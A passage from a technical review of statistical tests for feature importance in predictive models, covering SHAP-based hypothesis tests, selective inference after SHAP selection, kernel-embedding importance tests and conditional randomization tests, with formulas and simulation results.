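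In the variance formula above, that interval accounts for something like $B_j/m$ and omits $A_j/n$. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 random orders makes it ten times narrower without any new patients. The analyst can use it to check whether the computer has run long enough, but a useless feature's interval can exclude zero because of chance variation in the training or test data. Burk and colleagues compute SAGE scores in their R package but leave these intervals out of its inference methods because "their coverage is unclear".

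### SHAP values for a single prediction

Doctors often want to know why a model gave a particular patient a high risk, which is the question SHAP values address. Williamson and Feng define a version of their score for a subpopulation, such as patients over 80, by measuring predictiveness only within it. Uncertainty grows as the subpopulation shrinks, and their theory doesn't cover a single patient. They write that valid inference in that case "appears difficult, if not impossible". Each patient has only one outcome, which isn't enough to estimate how predictable that outcome was.

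Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, test a hypothesis about the model instead of the patient's outcome. They take a fixed model $f$ with outputs between 0 and 1, one input $x$, a feature $j$, and a subset $C$ of the other features. Let $\tilde X_C$ be an input that keeps the patient's own values for the features in $C$ and fills in the rest at random, from their distribution among people who share those values. The null hypothesis is

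$$f(\tilde X_{C \cup \{j\}}) \text{ and } f(\tilde X_C) \text{ have the same distribution}$$

For example, if $C$ consists of blood pressure and weight, and $j$ is age, the null hypothesis is that fixing the patient's age as well would not change the distribution of the model's output.

To test this, the analyst generates an input with the patient's age fixed and records the output $t$, or the average output over several such inputs. The analyst then generates $K$ comparison values in the same way, but without fixing age. The p-value is $(1 + b)/(K + 1)$, where $b$ is the number of comparison values at least as large as $t$. If the null is true, all $K + 1$ values come from the same distribution and $t$ is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the p-value is valid for any model.

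Teneggi and colleagues then link this test to SHAP values. Let $\gamma$ be the average change in output from fixing feature $j$ on top of $C$, which is one term of the feature's Shapley average. With single draws rather than averages, the expected p-value satisfies

$$E[\hat p] \le 1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\gamma \quad \text{always}, \qquad E[\hat p] \ge \frac{1 + K\gamma^2}{K+1} \quad \text{if } \gamma < 0$$

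For large $K$, the upper bound guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.95, meaning that fixing one feature changes the output from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The lower bound rules out an expected p-value below 0.05 if $\gamma$ is below about −0.22. For values of $\gamma$ in between, the bounds don't determine whether the expected p-value is below 0.05.

They also combine the tests for all subsets $C$ into one test of whether the feature changes the output distribution for at least one subset. Twice the Shapley-weighted average of the p-values is a valid p-value for this test, and its expected value is at most about $2(1 - \phi_j)$, where $\phi_j$ is the feature's SHAP value for this patient. In their introduction, they give the example of a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have SHAP values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. The bounds are 1.4, 1.7,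 1.3 and 1.6, which are uninformative because p-values cannot exceed 1. A SHAP value would have to be at least about 0.975 to guarantee an expected p-value of 0.05 or less.

These results connect SHAP values to hypothesis testing, but they don't provide a usable cutoff for them. An analyst who wants p-values has to run the randomization test, which requires knowing the distribution of the missing features given the fixed ones.

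The test doesn't contradict Williamson and Feng, because it describes a fixed model's behavior and never uses the patient's outcome. But it has the same problem as other tests of a fixed model. As the analyst averages over more random inputs, the p-value approaches $1/(K+1)$ for any positive $\gamma$, however small, so enough computing makes nearly every positive effect significant.

Other work uses SHAP values to make inferences about more than one patient. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) tests a feature's overall importance by treating the SHAP values of separate test patients as independent draws, given the trained model. The result still depends on that one model. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* instead targets the SHAP values of the best possible predictor. Averaging the absolute or squared SHAP values from a fitted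 model gives a biased estimate of their population average, so the method adds correction terms. It also smooths out the absolute value's kink at zero. The paper also cites a kernel-smoothing method that gives intervals for the SHAP value at a single point, but their precision improves more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. Inference at a single point is therefore possible if the target is the best predictor's output rather than its predictiveness.

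### P-values after choosing features by SHAP

Many analysts compute SHAP values, keep the top few features, and then want a p-value for each. An ordinary test on the same data is invalid because the features were chosen for looking important in that data. For example, if ten features are useless and their p-values are independent, the smallest p-value is below 0.05 about 40% of the time. Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the result only with data sets that would have led to the same selection.

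Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to a trained model in *φ-test*. They rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value and keep the top ones. They then fit a linear regression to the model's *predictions* using those features, with a procedure such as the lasso that may drop some more. Finally, they test whether each remaining feature's coefficient is zero, using a normal distribution cut off at the values that would have changed the lasso's selection.

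In their experiments, they used a simpler approach, selecting features on one half of the training data and running ordinary t-tests on the other. In an air-quality data set, nitrogen dioxide had a SHAP score of 0.060 and a p-value of 0.12, so its coefficient was not clearly different from zero. The other four selected features had p-values near zero.

These p-values come from a linear regression, called a surrogate model, which can miss important features. A feature that raises the prediction at both low and high values can matter a great deal and still have a slope of zero. In a revised version of the paper, average household occupancy ranked second by SHAP in a model of California house prices, but its coefficient had a p-value of 0.56. Some surrogates also fit badly. On a robot-arm data set, a linear model with the five selected features had only 49% of the boosted-tree model's R-squared.

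The regression doesn't use the outcomes, so a small p-value means that the model's predictions have a linear trend in the feature, which may not exist in the population. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't account for uncertainty from training the model. The guarantees also assume normally distributed noise around the regression line, but a fixed model's predictions have no noise, and the scatter around the line comes from the part of the model that isn't linear.

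The original φ-test's correction for selection is also incomplete. Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, point out that it treats the set of features that passed the SHAP ranking as fixed, although the ranking depends on the same predictions. The revised version no longer claims to adjust for selection.

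Shida and colleagues give an exact test for a narrower case. They score each feature by its Shapley-weighted reduction in the training loss of a penalized regression on smooth curves, and select the $k$ highest. Every score is then a quadratic function of the outcomes, so they can work out exactly which changes to the outcomes would leave the selected set and the penalty unchanged, and compute the p-value within that range. The test controls type I error at any sample size if the features are fixed and the noise is independent and normal with a known variance.

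The null hypothesis also covers only the selected features. With two selected, it is that the tested feature adds nothing either alone or alongside the other, so a proxy for an unselected feature can be significant. The method also goes through every subset of features, which is practical for the ten in the simulations but not for 37. An analyst with more features can select them on one half of the data and run a population test on the other half, which loses some power but works with any model.

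## Testing importance with kernel methods

For explained variance, a leave-one-out score is the average squared gap between the best predictions with and without the feature, which makes it hard to test at zero. Morzywołek and colleagues estimate the gap itself instead. This helps for the same reason that a regression slope is easier to test than its square. If the true slope is zero, the estimated slope still has an ordinary standard error, but the squared slope's standard error shrinks to zero.

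The gap can differ from person to person, so the quantity to estimate is a function rather than a single number like a slope. The null hypothesis is that this function is zero for everyone.

### Importance as a function

Let $\mu_S(x)$ be the best prediction for a person with feature values $x$, using only the features in the set $S$. Morzywołek's team writes every importance measure as a weighted sum of such predictions:

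$$\gamma(x) = \sum_{S} \omega_S\,\mu_S(x)$$

For leave-one-out, the weight is 1 on the full set of features, −1 on the set without feature $j$, and 0 on every other set. For keep-one-in, it is 1 on feature $j$ alone, −1 on the empty set, and 0 on every other set. For Shapley, each set without feature $j$ gets the negative of its usual Shapley weight, and the same set with $j$ added gets that weight with a positive sign.

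In the earlier example with two features of correlation 0.6 and $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, the functions are:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $x_1 - 0.6x_2$ | 0 |
| Keep-one-in | $x_1$ | $0.6x_2$ |
| Shapley | $x_1 - 0.3x_2$ | $0.3x_2$ |

Someone with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 1$ has a leave-one-out importance of zero for $X_1$, because $X_2$ alone gives the right prediction for that person. Other people have positive or negative values. Rejecting the null therefore shows that the feature matters for some people, but not how many.

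Contributions of opposite sign could cancel in a Shapley average and leave it near zero, as Morzywołek and colleagues mention, but they can't cancel exactly for everyone. Multiplying the Shapley function by the full model's best prediction and averaging over the population gives the feature's Shapley score in explained variance. If the function is zero for everyone, so is the score, which means the feature adds nothing to any subset.

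### Smoothing with a kernel

With continuous features, hardly any two people have the same values, so an estimate of $\gamma$ at a single point has to use data from people with similar values. Luedtke and Chung (2023), in *One-Step Estimation of Differentiable Hilbert-Valued Parameters*, note that the error of such estimates typically shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. They show how to estimate a whole function at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate if it meets a smoothness condition. Morzywołek's team meets that condition by smoothing the importance function with a kernel.

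A kernel $K(x, x')$ is a function that measures how similar two people are. The Gaussian kernel is

$$K(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the bandwidth. Two identical people have a similarity of 1. At a distance of one bandwidth it is 0.61, at two it is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01. The smoothed importance function, called the kernel embedding, is

$$\gamma^K(x) = E\big[K(x, X')\,\gamma(X')\big]$$

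The function's value at $x$ is the average, over the population, of each person's importance times their similarity to $x$, so ordinary large-sample statistics applies to it.

Although smoothing usually destroys detail, a feature that matters cannot have a smoothed importance of zero everywhere if the kernel is universal. A kernel is universal if weighted sums of the curves $K(x, \cdot)$ can come as close as we like to any continuous function. If $\gamma^K$ is zero everywhere, then the average of $\gamma$ times any of these curves is zero, and so is the average of $\gamma$ times anything they can approximate. That includes $\gamma$ itself, so the average of $\gamma^2$ is zero. The Gaussian kernel is universal if the features have a bounded range.

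The linear kernel $K(x, x') = xx'$ is not universal. Suppose the only feature is standard normal and has importance function $x^2 - 1$, so that both high and low values raise the prediction. The smoothed function at $x$ is $x$ times the average of $X'(X'^2 - 1)$, which is zero. A test with this kernel would miss the feature at any sample size.

The last ingredient is the kernel norm, which measures the size of the smoothed function:

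$$\|\gamma^K\|^2 = E\big[\gamma(X)\,K(X, X')\,\gamma(X')\big]$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two people drawn independently. The norm is large if the feature's importance tends to have the same sign for similar people, and with a universal kernel it is zero only if the feature has no importance for anyone.

### The test, step by step

1. Fit a model for $\mu_S$ for each set $S$ with a nonzero weight, preferably with cross-fitting. For leave-one-out and keep-one-in there are only two sets.
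2. For each set, estimate $\kappa_S(x)$, the average of the curves $K(\cdot, X)$ among people who share the person's values for the features in $S$. Morzywołek and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, a penalized regression built from the kernel.
3. Estimate the smoothed importance function by

$$\hat\gamma^K(\cdot) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_S \omega_S\Big[\hat\mu_S(X_i)\,K(\cdot, X_i) + \big\{Y_i - \hat\mu_S(X_i)\big\}\,\hat\kappa_S(X_i)(\cdot)\Big]$$

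4. Compute $n\|\hat\gamma^K\|^2$.
5. Draw $n$ cases from the data with replacement and average their estimated influence functions. Subtract the average for the original data, take the squared norm and multiply by $n$. Repeat thousands of times without refitting any model.
6. Reject the null at the 5% level if the value from step 4 is larger than 95% of the bootstrap values.

The first term in step 3 plugs in the fitted models. The second, which comes from the influence function, corrects their bias. If a model's predictions are 0.1 too low for some group of people, the plug-in term is too low for that group, but the residuals $Y_i - \hat\mu_S(X_i)$ average 0.1 and largely make up the difference.

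Subtracting the original average in step 5 makes the bootstrap values scatter around zero, as the estimate would if the feature were useless. The norms are easy to compute because every function involved is a weighted sum of $n$ kernel curves and can be stored as $n$ weights.

### Why no sample splitting is needed

For leave-one-out, the full model cancels and the estimate becomes a product of two residuals:

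$$\hat\gamma^K(\cdot) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[K(\cdot, X_i) - \hat\kappa_{-j}(X_i)(\cdot)\big]\,\big[Y_i - \hat\mu_{-j}(X_i)\big]$$

The first bracket is the part of the person's kernel curve that the other features don't predict, and the second is the part of the outcome that they don't predict. For example, suppose the only feature is standard normal, the bandwidth is 1, and a person with $x = 1$ has an outcome 2 units above average. This person contributes about $0.90/n$ to the estimate at $x = 1$ and $-0.83/n$ at $x = -1$.

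The influence function is this product minus $\gamma^K$. If the feature is useless, the second bracket is pure noise, but both brackets still vary from person to person. The influence function is therefore not zero, and the estimate has ordinary scatter of order $1/\sqrt n$ under the null, except when the other features completely determine the feature, as with an exact duplicate, or when the outcome has no noise.

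The remaining bias is the average product of the errors in $\hat\mu_{-j}$ and $\hat\kappa_{-j}$. If both errors are of order $r$, the bias is of order $r^2$. Its ratio to the scatter is then of order $r^2\sqrt n$, which vanishes if $r$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. For the paired leave-one-out test, the ratio was of order $r\sqrt n$, which isn't small for flexible models. The bias can also be small when one regression is poor, if the other is accurate enough. For Shapley functions, the condition on $r$ applies to every subset in the sum.

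### What the bandwidth hides

A universal kernel loses no information about the population, but in a finite sample the bandwidth matters a great deal. Suppose a single standard normal feature explains 3% of the variance of an outcome with variance 1, and there are 2,000 cases. The effect is either a straight line or a wave proportional to $\sin(5x)$. If the only thing to estimate besides the function is the average outcome, the expected values of the test statistic $n\|\hat\gamma^K\|^2$ are roughly:

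| | Bandwidth 1 | Bandwidth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Useless feature | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Straight-line effect | 12 | 5 |
| Wave effect | 0.4 | 6 |
| Cutoff for a 5% test | 1.2 | 1.6 |

With a bandwidth of 1, the test detects the straight line easily but would need around 200,000 cases to detect the wave, because the wave's peaks and troughs average out. With a bandwidth of 0.2, both effects are well above the cutoff.

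Morzywołek and colleagues recommend the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of cases. For one standard normal feature that distance is about 0.95, so the heuristic would choose a bandwidth very close to the one in the left column. They studied only the Gaussian kernel with this bandwidth and list other choices as future work. In their theory, which is consistent with the table, the test has power against effects of order $1/\sqrt n$ whose shape stays fixed as the sample grows, but not against effects whose shape keeps changing.

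### Two intervals for the norm

The usual interval, an estimate plus or minus two standard errors, doesn't work for the kernel norm because the norm can't be negative and its estimate isn't normally distributed when the true value is zero. Estimating the norm also reintroduces the degeneracy that the test avoids, because a norm is computed from a square. Morzywołek and colleagues therefore propose two other intervals.

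The simpler one is

$$\|\hat\gamma^K\| \pm \sqrt{\hat\xi/n}$$

where $\hat\xi$ is the 95th percentile of the bootstrap values from step 5. With probability approaching 95%, the true function is within $\sqrt{\hat\xi/n}$ of the estimated one, and the lengths of two functions can't differ by more than the distance between them. This interval contains zero exactly when the test doesn't reject. It is generally too wide if the feature matters, because it allows for errors in every direction, while only errors along the function change its length much.

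The other interval uses the delta method, a standard way to get the distribution of a transformed estimate. If the feature matters, the squared norm is approximately normal, so the analyst builds an interval for the square and takes square roots:

$$\sqrt{\|\hat\gamma^K\|^2 - 2\hat\varsigma/\sqrt n}\quad\text{to}\quad\sqrt{\|\hat\gamma^K\|^2 + 2\hat\varsigma/\sqrt n}$$

Here $\hat\varsigma$ is 1.96 times the estimated standard deviation of the influence function's inner product with $\hat\gamma^K$. If the number under the left root is negative, the interval starts at zero. That standard deviation is zero when the feature is useless, so this case needs separate handling: if the test doesn't reject, the analyst extends the interval to include zero. (The theorem as printed uses $\hat\varsigma$ for that check, but its proof relies on the test, so anyone coding it should use $\hat\xi$.)

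For the straight-line effect with bandwidth 1, the norm is 0.076. If the estimate equals the true value, the simple interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.10. The delta-method interval runs from about 0.051 to 0.095 and is not symmetric around 0.076.

Both intervals describe the smoothed function. A norm of 0.076 isn't a share of variance, and it depends on the bandwidth. The wave explains as much variance as the line, but with a bandwidth of 1 its norm is about 0.002. Ranking features by kernel norm therefore favors features with smooth effects.

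The bootstrap also gives a confidence band for the whole smoothed function. With a Gaussian kernel, the band extends $\sqrt{\hat\xi/n}$ above and below the estimate at every point, so it can show for which people the smoothed importance is clearly positive or negative. Restricting the kernel average to one region, such as people over 65, restricts the null to that region.

### From prediction to treatment effects

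Morzywołek's team developed the method to find which features explain why a treatment helps some people more than others. In a trial where some people get a vaccine and the rest get a placebo, the target is each person's expected benefit, meaning the average difference between outcomes with the vaccine and with the placebo among people with the same features.

Nobody gets both the vaccine and the placebo, so the benefit is never visible for any one person. The method uses a stand-in for it, called a pseudo-outcome:

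$$\psi = \frac{2a - 1}{g(a \mid x)}\big\{y - \mu(a, x)\big\} + \mu(1, x) - \mu(0, x)$$

Here $a$ is 1 for the vaccine and 0 for the placebo, $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a person with features $x$ ends up in group $a$, and $\mu(a, x)$ is that person's expected outcome in group $a$. For example, suppose a trial assigns people by coin flip, and one person's expected antibody level is 3 with the vaccine and 1 with the placebo. If the person got the vaccine and reached 3.5, the pseudo-outcome is $0.5/0.5 + 3 - 1 = 3$. If the person got the placebo and reached 1.5, it is $-0.5/0.5 + 3 - 1 = 1$. Among people with the same features, the pseudo-outcomes average to the true benefit.

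This works only if everyone had some chance of being in either group and the features account for any difference between the groups that also affects the outcome. A randomized trial satisfies both conditions by design. In other data, the product of the errors in $g$ and $\mu$ must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

For ordinary prediction, the analyst replaces $\psi$ with the outcome $Y$, as in the formulas above, and drops the conditions about treatment. The rest of the procedure is the same, but the simulations cover only treatment effects.

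### How the test did in simulations

In the main simulation, Morzywołek and colleagues generated five features with a correlation of 0, 0.4 or 0.8 and tested the first. The benefit of treatment depended on the other four features and, in some settings, on the first, either linearly or through the rapidly oscillating function $\sin(5\pi x_1)$. They generated 1,000 data sets at each sample size (250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000) and drew 5,000 bootstrap samples for each test. They estimated the outcomes and treatment probabilities with random forests and the benefit with kernel ridge regression.

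The type I error rate stayed under control for all three measures at every correlation. Power was low in small samples and rose substantially with more data. Low power may help explain why no test detected age in the vaccine trial, where the analysis covered only 597 of the participants.

For the Shapley version, they averaged over 40 randomly chosen orders of adding the features instead of all 120. This neither raised the type I error rate nor lowered power noticeably. They recommend sampling more orders than there are cases, so that the sampling error is negligible, and 40 is far below that. The small sample matters less for the test, because a feature that adds nothing to any subset also adds nothing in any of the 40 orders, so it can't look important just because few orders were sampled. It matters more for the norm's interval, which ignores the error from sampling orders.

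A second simulation had ten features, five of them irrelevant. The researchers didn't compute exact Shapley values because that would take too much computation, but the approximation with 40 orders had reasonable type I error and power. They also changed the penalty in the kernel ridge regression from $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ to $\log^2 n/\sqrt n$, which is about 21 times as large at 2,000 cases. Analysts usually choose this penalty by cross-validation, but the researchers skipped this to save time, so the results are weaker evidence about a data set where nobody knows a good penalty in advance.

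The closest competitor is a test by Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2022), in *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous causal effects*. Their score is the variance in benefit that a feature explains beyond the other features. Its influence function, like that of the ordinary leave-one-out score, vanishes when the true score is zero, so they suggest sample splitting. They expected the ordinary unsplit test to be too conservative in that case, but in their simulation with 5,000 cases, the ordinary 95% intervals for a feature with a true leave-one-out score of zero contained zero less than 95% of the time.

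Morzywołek and colleagues adapted the public code for this method to test leave-one-out importance in their five-feature simulation. It did much better with generalized additive models, which add up a smooth curve for each feature and which Hines's team had used, than with random forests. Even then, it did not adequately control the type I error rate at these sample sizes. It had less power than the kernel test against the straight line and more against the wave, as the bandwidth calculation above would predict. The comparison covers only one simulation design and was run by the kernel test's developers, but the kernel test looks like the better choice when effects are smooth and samples are moderate.

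The kernel test needs a lot of memory and computation in large samples. The matrix of similarities between all pairs of cases has $n^2$ entries, so 100,000 cases would take about 80 gigabytes, and kernel ridge regression has to invert a matrix of that size for every subset of features. Approximating the matrix with a much smaller one reduces both memory and computation considerably, but the published simulations use at most 2,000 cases.

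### Kernel tests of conditional independence

Related tests check whether the feature and the outcome are conditionally independent given the other features. The best known is the kernel conditional independence (KCI) test. It also multiplies residuals, but it applies a kernel to the outcome as well, so it can detect a feature that changes only the spread of outcomes, like the blood-pressure drug in an earlier example. The test from Morzywołek's team would miss that drug because it considers only average outcomes. With a Gaussian kernel, their leave-one-out test for ordinary prediction targets the same quantity as a KCI test that leaves the outcome untransformed. KCI's calibration problems may therefore affect their test too.

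Some of these problems have no general solution. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two variables that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two are conditionally independent given the third, but no realistic test could detect this, so they look strongly dependent. More ordinary errors in the regressions can also raise the type I error rate. In one of the paper's simulations, the rate was 21% when the regressions and the dependence involved the same features, and 10% when they involved different ones. Splitting the sample doesn't fix this, because errors from separately trained regressions can still be correlated.

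To avoid a badly chosen bandwidth for KCI's kernel on the other features, He and colleagues also tried picking the one with the highest estimated power on a training split. This improved power but tended to favor bandwidths that picked up regression errors. With 200 training cases, the type I error rate rose sharply at some bandwidths, while with 1,000 it stayed under control at all of them. An analyst who tunes the bandwidth should therefore check the type I error rate on simulated data where the null is true.

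Several recent papers reduce the inflation of type I error without removing it. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) proposes SplitKCI, which lowers the bias and gives steadier type I error rates but has slightly less power. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, adapt the KCI statistic to data that arrive in batches, so the analyst can stop at any time. They subtract a correction from each batch's evidence to offset bias. This greatly reduces false rejections, but the exact type I error guarantee holds only for an ideal version of the correction.

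Combining tests can also magnify small calibration errors. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) reports that Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the p-values, sometimes amplified the type I errors of a kernel test even after better calibration. Tippett's method, which uses only the smallest p-value, worked better.

He et al. attribute the difficulty to having to estimate the regressions. If the analyst knew exactly how the feature and the outcome depend on the other features, a KCI test with a conservative cutoff would be valid at any sample size.

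## Getting p-values by replacing a feature with random substitutes

An exact test requires knowing how the feature depends on the other features, but the outcome can depend on all of them in any way. The analyst repeatedly replaces the feature's column with random substitutes drawn from its distribution given the other features, scores each version of the data, and ranks the real score among the results. The p-value comes from this rank instead of a standard error, so the test still works when the true importance is zero and the standard error collapses.

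### Why plain shuffling gives false signals

The simplest substitute is a shuffled copy of the feature's own column, as in permutation importance. Shuffling breaks the feature's link to the outcome, but also its links to the other features. In the intensive-care data, shuffling the minimum heart rate would give some patients a minimum above their maximum. The model was not trained on such patients, so its predictions for them are close to arbitrary.

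Less extreme cases are common too. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.45. After one of them is shuffled, the gap is more than three times that size in about 34% of data points, compared with 0.3% in the real data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) consider this a flaw in all methods that shuffle without restriction, and propose alternatives that reduce or eliminate it.

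Even ordinary least squares gives correlated features larger scores. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that shuffling a feature raises the mean squared error on the training data by, on average, twice the feature's squared coefficient times its variance. A useless feature's coefficient is only noise, which grows with the feature's correlation with other features. If it has a correlation of 0.9 with one other feature, its average score is about five times what it would be without the correlation.

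More test data does not remove the false signal. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, prove for linear models that a useless but correlated feature keeps a nonzero permutation score however large the test set, as long as the fitted model is imperfect. For example, let $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ with a noise variance of 1, and let $X_2$ be a useless feature with a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$. Suppose the fitted model predicts $0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2$, since a regression that penalizes large coefficients tends to share weight between correlated features. If the substitute for $X_2$ has variance 1 and a correlation of $r$ with $X_1$, the squared error rises on average by

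$$2 \times 0.2 \times (1 - 0.8) \times (0.9 - r)$$

With 1,000 test cases and a one-sided 5% test on the paired differences, the results are:

| Substitute for $X_2$ | Correlation $r$ | Average score | Average z | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled column | 0 | 0.072 | 3.9 | 99% |
| Draws from a slightly wrong distribution | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 21% |
| Draws from the right distribution | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

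Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, tested plain shuffling in a simulation with 500 cases and 500 features, 40 of which mattered. Every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. They aimed for 10% of the flagged features to be false discoveries, but nearly 80% were.

### The conditional randomization test

*Panning for Gold* (2016) proposed drawing the substitutes from the feature's distribution given the other features. The test has five steps:

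1. Choose a score that tends to be large when the feature matters, and compute it on the real data. Call the result $T$.
2. For each case, draw a substitute value from the feature's distribution among cases with the same values of the other features. Ignore the outcome.
3. Put the substitutes in place of the real column and recompute the score in the same way, including any model fitting.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ substitute scores.
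5. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of substitute scores at least as large as } T}{B + 1}$$

With $B = 199$ draws, if three substitute scores are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $4/200 = 0.02$.

If the outcome adds no information about the feature once the other features are known (conditional independence), the real column is another draw from the distribution that produced the substitutes. The p-value is therefore valid for the same reason as in the SHAP-XRT test. The real score is in the top ten of the 200 exactly 5% of the time, or less often if there are ties.

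This holds at any sample size, for any score and any model. A bad model reduces the test's power but doesn't cause false positives. The test also checks full conditional independence, not just whether the average outcome depends on the feature. With a score based on the predicted probability of each outcome, it could detect the effect of the blood-pressure drug from an earlier example.

The smallest possible p-value with 199 draws is 0.005, so a long list of features needs many more draws. If the score depends on refitting the model, each draw also requires a new fit. For the 37 intensive-care features, 199 draws per feature would take 7,364 fits, compared with 190 for cross-fitted leave-one-out scores.

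The test is exact only if the analyst knows the feature's distribution given the others. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes this "model-X" approach as making as many assumptions as possible about the features and as few as possible about how the outcome depends on them. In a randomized trial, the analyst knows the distribution of the treatment because the researchers chose it, but the analyst has to estimate the distribution of most other features.

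Estimating how a feature depends on the others can still be easier than modeling the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that features often have simple relationships with each other, for example because they come from the same measuring device, and that unlabeled data are often plentiful. A hospital might have lab results for 100,000 patients but know the outcome for only 2,000, and it can use all 100,000 to estimate how one lab result depends on the others.

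### The holdout version

Tansey's team avoids refitting by scoring a fixed model on held-out data. The analyst fits one model on the training set and computes its average error on the test set. They then replace the feature's test-set column with substitutes and recompute the error, repeating this step $K$ times. The p-value is one plus the number of substitute errors no larger than the real one, divided by $K + 1$. It is valid for the same reason as before, and the same fitted model can be used for every feature.

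With 1,000 test cases and 9,999 draws, testing each feature can still take about 10 million predictions. Tansey and colleagues reduce this by computing each case's error in advance for a grid of possible feature values. A grid of 50 values takes 50,000 predictions per feature, and the errors for each draw can then be looked up.

The drawback is that only the test set, often 10–20% of the data, contributes evidence. A cross-validated version fits a model for each fold and evaluates every case, which clearly raised power in a simulation, even with five folds. Its validity is unproven because a case's real feature value helps train the models for the other folds while its substitutes do not, so the real column can no longer be treated as another random draw. In experiments, though, the p-values were valid or conservative.

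The test's power depends on how well the model predicts. In the 500-feature simulation, the cross-validated test found about 45% of the important features with a lasso, the best of the models tested. With a random forest of 20 trees it found few, even for a model of that accuracy. This is probably because a substitute close to the real value often falls on the same side of every split, so the prediction doesn't change and the tie counts against the feature.

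### When the analyst has to estimate the distribution

The p-values are approximate when the substitutes are drawn from an estimated distribution. In the same simulation, Tansey's team used neural networks to estimate each feature's distribution given the others. The share of false discoveries was far below the 80% from plain shuffling but still above the 10% target. They then fitted 100 networks per feature on resampled data to measure the uncertainty in each draw's estimated probability. Draws that did at least as well as the real column got a weight from the high end of the plausible range, and the rest got one from the low end, which pushes p-values up. This brought the share of false discoveries close to the target with little loss of power.

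The type of feature limits the choice of method for generating substitutes. Burk and colleagues offer several in their R package. Sampling from a multivariate normal distribution is fast but only works for continuous features. Conditional inference trees also handle categories, as do adversarial random forests, which are more flexible but take more computation.

Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, uses TabPFN both to predict the outcome from all the features and to predict the tested feature from the others. TabPFN is a neural network already trained on a huge number of synthetic data sets. Given a new table, it returns a full probability distribution for each prediction without further training. The score is the average log probability of the real outcomes in a held-out 20% of the data, and each test uses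 1,000 draws.

On 11 simulated data sets, the type I error rate was between 0 and 0.10, and in eight of them the test found every important feature. Salem suggests that the rate of 0.10, on data with two correlated features, came from errors in the estimated distribution. But with only five repetitions, that rate is two false rejections in 20 tests, which would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Over all the data sets, the rates work out to about eight false rejections in 280 tests of useless features, or 3%. This is encouraging, but there is much too little data to show that the method works for any particular kind of correlation.

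Power was zero on a data set where $Y = \sin(X_1) + \text{noise}$ and $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus a little noise. Salem attributes this to nonlinearity, but the more likely cause is that $X_2$ nearly duplicates $X_1$. $X_2$ determines $X_1$ to within about 0.1, so the substitutes barely differ from the real values.

### Comparing each case with its substitute

Another approach needs less computation. It draws one or a few substitutes per case and tests the paired differences in error. Watson and Wright (2019) call their version conditional predictive impact in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*. It uses knockoffs, a kind of substitute that analysts also use to select features without p-values. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.

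The analyst fits one model and records, for each held-out case, how much the error rises when the knockoff replaces the real value. In large samples, a one-sided t-test checks whether the average rise is above zero. In small samples, Fisher's exact test compares the average rise with the averages obtained by randomly switching the labels "real" and "knockoff" within each case.

The null hypothesis is that the model predicts no better with the real feature than with its knockoff. This hypothesis is weaker than conditional independence if the error measure reflects only average outcomes. Unlike the paired leave-one-out test, this test uses the same model for both predictions, which avoids bias from training two models separately. With correct knockoffs, the differences for a useless feature average to zero or below even if the model is poor.

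Watson and Wright simulated 10,000 data sets of 1,000 cases, with correlated features and both linear and nonlinear effects. Their test controlled the type I error rate with linear models, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. Leave-one-out was usually conservative, but rejected too often with neural networks on nonlinear data. An early version of Williamson's method, without sample splitting, had type I error rates of up to 100% with random forests.

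These simulations favored knockoffs because the features were normally distributed, as the knockoff generator assumed. Watson and Wright acknowledge that the test may not control type I error if the knockoffs are poor. They also applied it to 2,609 groups of genes in 94 breast tumor samples, replacing each group as a whole, and found 660 significant groups. Generating the knockoffs for 13,064 genes took about 49 hours. The error rate in that analysis is uncertain because the correlations between so many genes had to be estimated from so few samples.

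Chamma and colleagues build substitutes more simply, by predicting the feature from the others with a random forest and then adding another case's prediction error, chosen by shuffling. Someone with a predicted weight of 80 kg might get the error of a person who weighs 5 kg more than predicted, so the substitute is 85 kg. This works if the errors have the same distribution for everyone. It fails for a yes-or-no feature, where a predicted 0.3 plus an error of 0.6 gives the impossible value 0.9. For such features, they suggest sampling real values from the leaves of the forest.

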